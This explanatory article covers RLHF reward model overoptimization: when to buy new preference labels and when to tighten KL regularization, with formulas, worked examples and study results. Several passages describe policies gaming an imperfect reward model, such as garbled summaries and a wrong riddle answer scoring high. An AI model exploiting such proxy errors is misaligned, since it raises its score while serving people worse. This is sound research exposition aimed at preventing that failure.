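# When an AI developer should collect new human preferences and when it should regularize harder

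## The decision and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments. Labelers see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those marks to score answers that nobody has judged. The developer then trains the language model to score well. But the score is only an estimate of what people want. Past some point, further training can raise the score while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

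Meta ran into this with the chat model behind the user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that on conversations sampled from user traffic, the reward model scored version 12's answer above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions had stayed between 50% and 65%, so by that measure the update looked unusually good. But in a seven-day test on real users, engagement depth, roughly how much active users used the product, fell by 2.9%. Version 11 had raised it by 18.2%. Meta had built the reward model to predict engagement, though engagement is not the same as quality.

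With further optimization, the failure becomes obvious to any reader. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts and deliberately over-optimized one of them. Its summary of a post by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons".

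A developer who expects this has two remedies. It can buy new labels on answers, retrain the reward model and continue training the language model. Or it can keep the reward model and rely on it less, by holding the language model closer to where it started, stopping training sooner, or lowering the scores of answers unlike any the labelers saw. These limits are called regularization, and lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers is called pessimism. New labels cost money and take time. A tighter limit is quick and inexpensive to impose, but it also rules out any real improvement beyond it.

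A developer can also collect new preferences and regularize harder at the same time, as Meta did. The team capped the reward model's win rate (the share of comparisons in which the new model's answer beats a fixed rival's) at 65%, aimed for 60%, and kept collecting labels from each new version's traffic. Engagement recovered in versions 13 to 15. The team had also changed its labeling guidelines and data mix after version 12, so it is unclear from these releases how much of the recovery was due to the cap.

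### One cycle on one prompt

An example from Stiennon and colleagues illustrates the whole cycle. A woman writes on Reddit that she dreads shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law. The model wrote two summaries of the post. Summary A says she doubts whether to try on dresses, which is wrong, and mentions her trouble with the bridal party. Summary B says she expects to cry and give offense, which is accurate but leaves out most of the post. Four labelers chose A and three chose B. The team had picked this pair as a hard case. Each of the seven judgments is a preference label, or comparison, and M is the number of comparisons a developer has.

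To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer y has a reward r(y), and the chance that a labeler prefers y to a rival y′ depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

When two responses have equal rewards, a labeler has a predicted 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the higher-reward response rises to 57% with a gap of 0.3 and 88% with a gap of 2. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these percentages, so the scale has no natural zero.

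The reward model is itself a language model with an added output that gives one number per answer. Training adjusts it so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices labelers made, by minimizing the average of −ln P over the labels. Taken alone, the seven labels on the wedding post would move the gap between A and B toward ln(4/3), about 0.29. Most pairs in a real dataset have only one label, so the reward model has to pool evidence across similar pairs. This lets it score new answers, but it also means the score is least reliable for answers that resemble nothing in the data.

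Next comes the language model itself, the policy: a rule that gives every possible answer a probability. The developer keeps a copy from before this training, the reference policy, and adjusts the policy to maximize

E[r] − λ·KL

Here E[r] is the average score of the policy's answers, KL measures how far the policy has moved from the reference, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer, and it keeps the answers near the ones on which the reward model was trained. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) also relied on the penalty to keep text coherent and on topic, since they asked labelers to judge only its style.

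The developer can stop there, or draw new answers from the trained policy, send them to labelers and repeat the process, which is called iterated RLHF.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an answer to the reference's probability for the same answer, averaged over the answers that the policy gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

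Suppose the wedding post had only two possible summaries, A and B, and the reference gave each half the time. A policy that gives A 90% of the time has moved 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37 nats. One that always gives A has moved ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is the maximum in this case. If the reference instead gave A only 1% of the time, raising A to 90% would take 3.8 nats, because the policy would have moved to an answer that the reference almost never gave.

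The penalized objective has an exact solution: the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With the even reference again and a reward gap of 0.3, the best policy gives A 73% of the time at λ = 0.3 and 99.8% of the time at λ = 0.05. Lowering λ therefore turns a four-to-three split among labelers into near-certainty without any change in the evidence.

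In practice, drift rises steeply as λ falls. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies from the same start against the same reward model, with λ at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and these ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues found that even runs with equal λ could finish at quite different distances, so in some experiments they adjusted λ during training to hit a chosen KL. A developer can also replace the penalty with a limit and maximize the score subject to KL ≤ K. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use this formulation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and ask how large K should be for a given M.

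Some developers skip the training. In best-of-n sampling they draw n answers from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest reward-model score. The usual formula for its distance from the reference is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 1.2 nats for n = 8 and 5.2 for n = 512. Even 60,000 draws reach only about 10. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is an upper bound and not, as earlier papers had assumed, the exact value. The two-summary case shows why. With eight draws from an even reference, the higher-scoring summary fails to turn up only once in 256 tries, and the true KL is 0.67 nats, against 1.2 by the formula. For long answers, where the same text hardly ever comes up twice, the formula is close.

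KL is an imperfect measure of how much a policy has been optimized. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimization, so five nats under one method should not be treated as equivalent to five nats under the other. A policy can drift in ways that don't affect reward, and a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior a great deal.

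Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the need for a separate reward model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) took the exact solution above and solved it for the reward, which equals λ·ln(policy/reference) plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the extra term cancels. The result is a formula for the labelers' choices in terms of the policy alone, which lets the developer fit the policy directly to the labels without sampling answers from it during training. The formula still contains λ, so a developer who uses DPO can still tighten or loosen the limit, and must still decide when the existing labels are no longer enough.

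### A model in place of the labelers

Studying any of this with people is expensive. Telling a 52% win rate from an even one takes thousands of judgments, and tracing how quality changes over a training run takes many such measurements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human labelers with an existing reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the gold reward, as true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by preferring whichever answer had the higher gold reward, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized against each smaller model's score, the proxy reward, and checked the results against the gold reward. This setup let them compute the gap between proxy and true quality at every step, whereas with people it has to be estimated anew each time.

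The gold model is deliberately larger than the proxy, to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains. Later studies kept this design. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a gold model of 7 billion parameters with proxies of 70 and 160 million. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Most of the measurements relevant to choosing between new labels and a tighter limit come from such simulations, so what the simulations leave out matters to that choice.

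First, they leave out disagreement. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. Labelers agreed with one another 71% of the time on summaries from a model before RLHF and 60% of the time on summaries from the model after it. The 60% figure has a margin of about six points either way, but the drop may mean that as a policy improves, its answers become harder to tell apart and the labels on them noisier. Noise can also hide progress. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models against single labels, accuracy stayed around 59 or 60%, and training seemed to have had almost no effect. On pairs where three labelers had all agreed, the same training had raised accuracy from 67% to 71%.

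A simulation can add random disagreement by drawing labels with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, as Aouad and colleagues did in some of their runs. Consistent human error is harder to simulate. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers checked summaries for accuracy by looking for copied sentences, and the trained models copied whole sentences. Standards can also shift as labelers gain practice or new ones join. Stiennon and colleagues checked for this by including the same kind of comparison in most batches, and the verdicts stayed roughly constant. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their method misses is the difference between what labelers mark and what people actually want. They add that gold and proxy models may resemble each other more than either resembles a person, in which case a proxy would do better in simulation than with real people. The simulations are therefore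 good evidence about errors from having too few labels, or labels in the wrong places, but weak evidence about errors in the labels themselves.

### Three meanings of "fresh labels"

The advice to collect fresh labels is ambiguous, and much of the apparent disagreement about whether it works comes from the ambiguity.

Collecting new preferences can mean drawing more answers from the same source as before and sending them to labelers, so that only M increases. The largest dataset of Aouad and colleagues is of this type, with 1,000 prompts, 600 answers to each from a fixed reference policy, and 300 pairs per prompt, for 300,000 comparisons in all. Such labels improve the reward model's scores for the kind of answer it has already seen.

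Collecting new preferences can mean collecting on-policy labels, which are labels on the current model's outputs, rather than offline labels on answers gathered beforehand. On-policy labels address poor coverage, where the labeled answers no longer represent what the policy produces. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) traces overoptimization to this mismatch between the policy's answers and those the reward model learned from. Meta's records suggest how large the effect can be. A reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 predicted 72.5% of the labels in that month's batch, but only 57.5% in the December batch and 51%, about chance, on comparisons from live chats in December. After retraining with the December labels included, it predicted 74% of the December batch and 67% of the live-chat comparisons.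 Users may have changed what they asked for in the meantime, so some of the drop may not come from the model's own drift. Ackermann and colleagues propose a correction that needs no new labels, which is to give more weight to the old comparisons that most resemble the policy's present answers. This can't help if none of the labeled answers resemble the present ones.

Collecting new preferences can also mean choosing which comparisons to label. In this approach, called active selection, the developer has more candidate comparisons than it can afford to label, so it estimates how informative each would be and buys labels for the most informative ones. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) analyzes a rule of this type for reward labels in general. The rule is to select, at each step, the item expected to remove the most remaining uncertainty.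 Under this rule, the part of the error that depends on labels shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels bought.

A developer can mix these, for instance by choosing the most informative pairs among the current model's outputs. But a finding about one does not carry over to the others. The mathematical results of Aouad and colleagues assume that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards. Labels from the original source satisfy that assumption, but answers from a trained policy don't, because earlier labels have already shaped them, and neither do pairs picked using a reward model. So if more labels from the original source turn out to help little, that is not yet a reason to avoid labeling the current model's outputs.

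## How optimizing against a reward model first helps and then hurts

Gao and colleagues used their simulated labelers to measure how true quality changes as a developer optimizes harder against one fixed reward model. In most runs the policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and the prompts were varied everyday instructions. They optimized by reinforcement learning, with the KL penalty set to zero in nearly all runs, and by best-of-n sampling, with n up to 60,000. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores so that 1 means one standard deviation above that average.

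Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises, flattens and then falls as the proxy model picks from more draws, while the proxy score keeps rising. Single prompts are more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten draws, a small proxy model picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked one about a pothole, which the gold model, itself only a model, scored at 0.55, above the sponge.

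### The two curves

The averages follow simple formulas if distance is measured as d = √KL. For best-of-n, the average gold score is

R = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it is

R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the decline counteracts that rise. Both depend on the optimization method and the reward model.

Aouad and colleagues explain the square root. Suppose the quality of the reference policy's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. For large n, the truly best of n answers lies about √(2 ln n) above the average. Picking it moves the policy about ln n nats, so d is about √(ln n) and the gain is roughly √2·d. They prove that no policy can gain more than √2·d at distance d. With a flawless reward model, the gain would therefore rise in a nearly straight line with d. An α below √2 or a β above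 zero reflects flaws in the reward model.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the result well. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. They tried several forms and kept the one that extrapolated best, but its slope at d = 0 is infinite, so it is probably wrong when d is very small.

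The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d* = α/(2β) and R* = α²/(4β)

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, with a gold score of 1. By the usual formula for best-of-n, that takes about 147 draws. At 60,000 draws the gold score would have slipped to 0.66, and the whole gain would be gone at 16 nats, or some 24 million draws. (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score. It is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

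For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, so

d* = exp(α/β − 1) and R* = βd*

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The gain falls to zero at about 148 nats. These coefficients are only examples, and the two sets of results don't show which method is better.

The formulas also show how much of the maximum gain a policy keeps if it misses the peak. With reinforcement learning, it keeps 85% at half the best distance and 61% at twice the best distance. With best-of-n, the figures are 75% and 0%. Since KL is the square of the distance d, these distances correspond to a quarter of the best KL and four times the best KL. A developer who knows the best KL only to within a factor of four therefore loses less by stopping too early than by stopping too late.

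A better reward model moves the peak to a much higher KL, so a KL limit that suited the old model may be far too tight for the new one. If β in the second example drops from 0.4 to 0.3, the best KL rises from 20 nats to about 106, and the peak gold score rises from 1.8 to 3.1. The best KL depends exponentially on a fitted coefficient, which makes it too sensitive to fitting errors to serve as a forecast, but the direction matches the experiments. As the reward model grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, β fell smoothly in both methods, and α in reinforcement learning hardly changed.

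### What changed the curve and what did not

Regularizing harder could help by stopping the policy nearer the peak or by raising the peak. Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty does either by training policies against the same reward model with different penalty strengths (λ). At any given KL, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping the training early would have done. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL without raising the gold score, which widened the gap between the two.

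If this holds generally, raising λ moves the policy along a curve that the reward model has already fixed. This helps when the policy has gone past the peak but lowers quality when it has not. To get above the peak, the developer needs a better reward model or another kind of restraint.

The paper warns that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training procedure, which were mostly left at their defaults. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far each update can take the policy from its own recent version, which slows the drift from the reference even at λ = 0. This indirect effect seemed to produce less overoptimization than the explicit penalty did, and the paper says the reason is unknown. The experiment is therefore good evidence about one penalty in one setup, but ensembles of reward models and other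 kinds of penalty need to be tested separately.

More labels did change the curve. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely improved on guessing. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger models did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to start improving, although other internal results at OpenAI reportedly contradicted this.

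They then checked whether the small datasets had failed only because training was too short. They trained one group of reward models on 2,000 comparisons once, a second on the same 2,000 four times, and a third on 8,000 different comparisons once. On held-out pairs, where guessing gives a loss of 0.693, the losses were 0.686, 0.684 and 0.655. Repeating the data did not change the gold score after optimization, while adding new comparisons improved it substantially. They had chosen 2,000 and 8,000 to lie on either side of the jump in performance, so a fourfold increase may help less at other dataset sizes. But a developer with a very small dataset can't make up for it by training longer.

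More data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β changed irregularly with dataset size, and the paper offers no rule as clean as the one for model size. Aouad and colleagues gave the first law for the number of labels in 2026. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss through model size or through more data.

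A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Since only two sizes were tested, this is at most a hint that the reward model, more than the policy, determines how far optimization can safely go.

### Why random error is not enough to explain the fall

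The simplest kind of noise in a reward model's scores explains why selected responses are worse than their scores suggest, but not why further optimization makes the responses themselves worse. Every score is partly error, and the highest scores tend to contain the largest upward errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is usually the one who has overestimated the item most.

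Suppose the proxy score s is the sum of true quality X and an error Z that has nothing to do with quality. Both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues show that answers with score s then have an average quality of

s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so answers that score 2 have an average quality of 1 and answers that score 4 have an average quality of 2. If the error variance is a quarter of the quality variance, the fraction is 80%. In both cases quality rises less than the score does, but answers with higher scores are still better on average. This kind of noise can therefore lower α, but it can't make the curve bend down.

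A constant error cannot cause the fall either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n under it never gets worse as n increases.

One possibility is that very large errors are more common than they would be in a normal distribution. If errors are normally distributed, a huge one is so improbable that an extreme score more likely comes from a good answer plus a moderate error. If they are heavy-tailed, an extreme score most likely comes from one huge error and is almost no evidence of the answer's quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that heavy-tailed errors can leave a policy with an enormous proxy reward but answers no better than those of the model it started from, even under a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also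 examined the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails, and they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out the corresponding cases for best-of-n when quality has an upper limit. With independent normal errors, quality keeps rising toward the maximum as n grows. With errors whose tail shrinks exponentially, it levels off. With heavier tails, it rises at first and then falls back to the quality of a random draw. It can fall below that level only if the error depends on the answer's quality, because otherwise the better answer still gets the higher score for any given error. They show that even normal errors can make the result worse than random if they are largest on the worst answers.

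Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to errors that depend on the answer. In their example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimization will then push the policy to lengths where this is no longer true. In other experiments, they had seen optimized policies write very long answers where a short one was preferable. On this view, β measures how badly the reward model fails on answers unlike those in its training data, and the obvious fix is to collect labels on such answers.

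An experiment by Khalaf and colleagues illustrates why such a failure shows up late. They generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy agree with true quality except among its highest scores, where they reversed the relation. In one version, the reversal covered the top 5% of answers. The answer the proxy scores highest comes from that 5% in 23% of cases with five draws and 92% with fifty. As the number of draws increased, quality first rose, because most of the selected answers came from the range where the proxy was right, and then fell.

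Quality often rises and then falls, but Khalaf and colleagues also describe steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. Which pattern occurs depends on how average quality changes as one moves up the proxy's ranking. Gui and colleagues tested 13 existing reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, 65 combinations in all, with 32 answers to each prompt. The top eighth of the ranking was worse than the average answer in six combinations, all in code generation. One of these reward models did best with two draws and had lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by 32. Three others made the results worse from the second draw on. But 32 draws is only about 2.5 nats, well short of the distances at which Gao and colleagues saw much of their decline, so the better results on the other tasks don't show that those reward models would avoid a decline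 over thousands of draws.

### The same pattern without a separate reward model

DPO trains the policy directly on preference labels, with no proxy score to optimize, but the decline still appears. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which fit the same labels with different losses, and ran each method at seven values of λ. GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

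For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. In runs with a loose KL limit, the best result often came a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, and the rest of the pass made the model worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the data confirm the rise and fall but don't show which of the two formulas describes it.

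The explanation starts with how loosely the labels constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy does the same. The loss is therefore identical whether the policy gives them 50% each or 0.5% each, and in the second case the remaining 99% goes to the answer nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny share of all possible answers, so many such solutions exist. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a small network on a single comparison, a good deal of probability moved to sequences outside the data.

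DPO contains λ, but its regularization acts only through the labeled pairs. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this regularization approximates a true KL penalty only while the policy is close to the reference. As the policy moves away, the regularization starts to lower the probability of both labeled answers, which raises the probability of unlabeled ones. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it computes the penalty on answers the current policy has just produced.

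A developer needs judgments of the model's outputs to find the peak, because the usual training statistics don't show where it is. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between a model's win rate and either its training loss or its accuracy at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. For IPO, they found a weak relation, which disappeared when they compared models of equal size.

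### Why a KL limit does not carry over between methods

All these curves have KL or its square root on the horizontal axis, but the best KL from one can't be applied to another, because the same KL reflects different changes to the policy under different methods.

Best-of-n samples answers from the reference policy and selects the one with the highest score. Two answers with equal scores keep the same relative probability as before, so the policy moves away from the reference only in ways that raise the score. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the result of the last one, and changes that don't affect the score can accumulate. Suppose the reference policy opens half its summaries in one way and half in another, equally good way. A policy that drifts into always using the first opening adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence from the reference without improving its score, and ten independent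 changes of this kind would add 6.9 nats. Gao and colleagues found that, in reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas under best-of-n it grows only with the logarithm of n.

Plotting the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL made the two methods look much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but then reached a higher peak gold score. The proxy score is therefore a better measure than KL of how hard methods trained against the same reward model have optimized. DPO has no proxy score, so it can't be compared this way.

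The KL figure for best-of-n also comes from a formula, whereas in reinforcement learning it is estimated from the policy's own answers. Beirami and colleagues constructed a case with five possible answers, the best of which has a probability of one in 10,000. The true KL stays almost flat until n is near 10,000, while the formula's value rises throughout.

Two versions of one method can reach different quality at the same KL, even with the same loss function and original labels. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, trained policies with the IPO loss on four public datasets. In one version, the training pairs came from a fixed dataset. In the other, the current policy generated the pairs, and a model trained on that same dataset picked the winners. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased in both versions,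 but the policies trained on their own answers generally did better at equal KL and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The comparison uses KL as a common budget despite the earlier warning, but its results mean that a developer who changes the training method has to locate the peak again.

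## How much more labels from the same source buy

Gao and colleagues found that more labels raise the peak, but they had no formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their formula, if the further labels are on answers from the original source, the best possible gain over the reference policy grows with √(ln M), which is very slow.

### The model and its ceiling

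Aouad and colleagues imagine a large stock of possible answers. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A new prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The developer fixes M pairs of answers in advance, knowing nothing about their rewards or about the prompts to come, and learns which answer in each pair is better. When a prompt arrives, the policy uses those labels to pick a relevant answer, while staying within K nats of a reference policy that ignores rewards. Its average gain over the reference is at most

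σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The smaller of the two terms limits the possible gain. With 10,000 labels and p = 0.01, the label term is 5.3, so no policy can gain more than about 3.3σ, however far it moves. If the developer lets the policy move only 3 nats, the limit drops to 2.4σ. About 950 labels are enough to reach that limit, and the other 9,000 don't raise it.

The KL half of the bound is the √2·d limit from the previous section, scaled by σ, and it holds for any amount of data. A policy K nats from the reference can at most confine itself to outcomes whose total probability under the reference was e^(−K), and the top e^(−K) of a bell curve begins roughly σ√(2K) above the average. The formal proof shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and setting t = √(2K)/σ gives σ√(2K).

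The label half comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which at most 2pM, on average, are relevant to the prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing an unlabeled answer yields an average reward. Even a policy trained on the exact reward of every labeled answer, which is more than comparisons can reveal, could do no better than choose the best relevant one or an unlabeled answer. The extra 1 in the formula covers the unlabeled option. The best of N draws from a bell curve is, on average, at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. This argument holds however the developer turns labels into scores, so a better training method can't exceed this limit.

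Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to it. They take √(2M) answers and compare every pair among them, which needs no more than M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. The policy then draws about e^K of the relevant ranked answers at random and gives the best, which is best-of-n with a perfect ranking. For large K and M its gain approaches

σ√(2·min{K, ln(p√(2M))})

Since ln √M is half of ln M, the ceiling is at most about √2 times as high. The gap is wider for ordinary numbers of labels. With 10,000 labels and every answer relevant, the ceiling is 4.5σ, while ranking 141 answers and taking the top one gains about 2.6σ. A knockout tournament with the same number of comparisons would find the best of 10,001 answers, a gain of about 3.9σ. But the pairs in a tournament depend on earlier results, and in this model the developer must fix the pairs in advance.

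The ceiling still holds when labelers make random Bradley–Terry errors. The construction also still works if each answer is scored by its share of wins, but the proof's allowance for error shrinks extremely slowly as the number of ranked answers grows. If a reward gap of σ gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, the allowance drops below σ only at around 10³⁵ ranked answers. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof for noisy labels and realistic numbers of answers.

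### How the KL allowance should grow

Aouad and colleagues conclude that, in practice, K should grow like ln(pM). If K is smaller, labels are wasted because the KL limit stops the policy before it has made full use of them. A larger K doesn't raise the ceiling, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the reward model's errors. Doubling M raises ln(pM) by ln 2, so it supports only 0.69 nats more, whatever p is. Ten times as many labels supports 2.3 nats more.

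The warning against too large a K does not follow from the theorem, because the ceiling levels off as K grows and never falls. In the proof, the proxy is each answer's expected reward given the labels, and a policy that maximizes this exactly can't do worse on average with a larger K. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured comes from reward models that estimate this expected reward imperfectly. How much harm an oversized K does therefore depends on the particular reward model, and the rule does not specify it.

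The rule is also more useful for changing a KL limit than for choosing the first one, because nobody has measured p for real prompts and the two formulas give different levels. With 10,000 labels and p = 1, the ceiling stops rising at 9.9 nats and the construction stops improving at about 5. A developer could find the best K for its present dataset by having people judge answers at several values of K, then raise it by up to 0.69 nats each time the dataset doubles. This still assumes that all the KL goes into raising reward, which is nearly true of best-of-n but not of reinforcement learning.

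### What a doubling is worth

If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 10,000 to 20,000 labels would increase it by 3.7%. Increasing the gain by 10% would take a total of about 69,000 labels, and doubling it would take 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶.

These figures are only illustrations, because the curves that Aouad and colleagues fit have the form a + b√(ln M), and the percentages depend heavily on the intercept a. The intercept is probably negative, since √(ln M) is already 2.5 at 600 labels, yet Gao and colleagues found that reward models barely improved on guessing below about 2,000. If the gain were proportional to √(ln M) − 2, the same doubling would add 10.8%, and a 10% improvement would need about 19,000 labels. To work out the break-even price of the next batch, a developer has to fit both coefficients to its own reward models.

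### The experiments

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with their 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons on each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. They tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold score.

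They repeated the analysis with exponential tilting, a second method that reweights the 8,192 answers by exp(r/λ), as an ideal KL-penalized policy would. They then fitted four curves, each with an intercept and a slope, to the peaks at ten dataset sizes. For five of the ten settings, the table gives R², the share of the variation in the peaks that each curve explains.

| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
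|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | noiseless | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | noiseless | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Growth is clearly not proportional to M or √M, but it is much less clear whether it follows √(ln M) or ln M. For the smallest proxy, the statistical tests found no significant difference between the two, and with noisy labels (33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones) ln M fitted slightly better. With noiseless labels, the tests favored √(ln M) for both larger proxies.

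Whether the gain grows as √(ln M) or ln M, where M is the number of labels, hardly matters to a developer buying labels. If both curves pass through the same gains at 600 and 300,000 labels, going on to 3 million adds another 30% of the gain made over that range on the √(ln M) curve and 37% on the ln M curve. A √M curve through the same two points would add 226%.

The experiments support the law for the height of the peak. Aouad and colleagues did not fit the KL at which the peak occurs, so the rule for K still rests on the theory. They also stopped at 8,192 draws, so they would have underestimated any peak beyond that point.

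They also leave the mechanism uncertain. In the theory, labels help only with answers that appear in the comparisons, but every test prompt in the experiments was new, so the reward model had to generalize to unseen answers. The theory therefore applies only by analogy, with each "answer" standing for a kind of answer. The theory also assumes that true rewards follow a bell curve, but on all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues checked, they had a longer tail on the low side. The good fit despite these differences suggests that the slow growth doesn't depend on the details of the model, but it doesn't confirm the explanation.

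Larger datasets also meant longer training, because each run made one pass through the data in batches of 600. The smallest dataset gave one update and the largest gave 500. Some of the early growth could therefore come from longer training. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over 2,000 comparisons did no better than one, which suggests that this effect is small.

The experiments used no human labels and trained no policy, and these omissions matter more for the decision. Both methods select or reweight answers from a fixed set, so neither produces the unfamiliar text that reinforcement learning can produce. Because the pairs were chosen without regard to reward, the law does not establish how much on-policy or actively selected labels would help. Aouad and colleagues name adaptive collection, human preferences and policy training as future work.

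### Evidence from human labels

Most of the evidence on human labels concerns the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, which also rises roughly logarithmically with the number of labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven sizes of reward model on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model approached the accuracy of a single human labeler.

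Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to Anthropic's comparisons of helpful answers:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·ln(P/10¹¹) + 0.015·ln(D/80,000)

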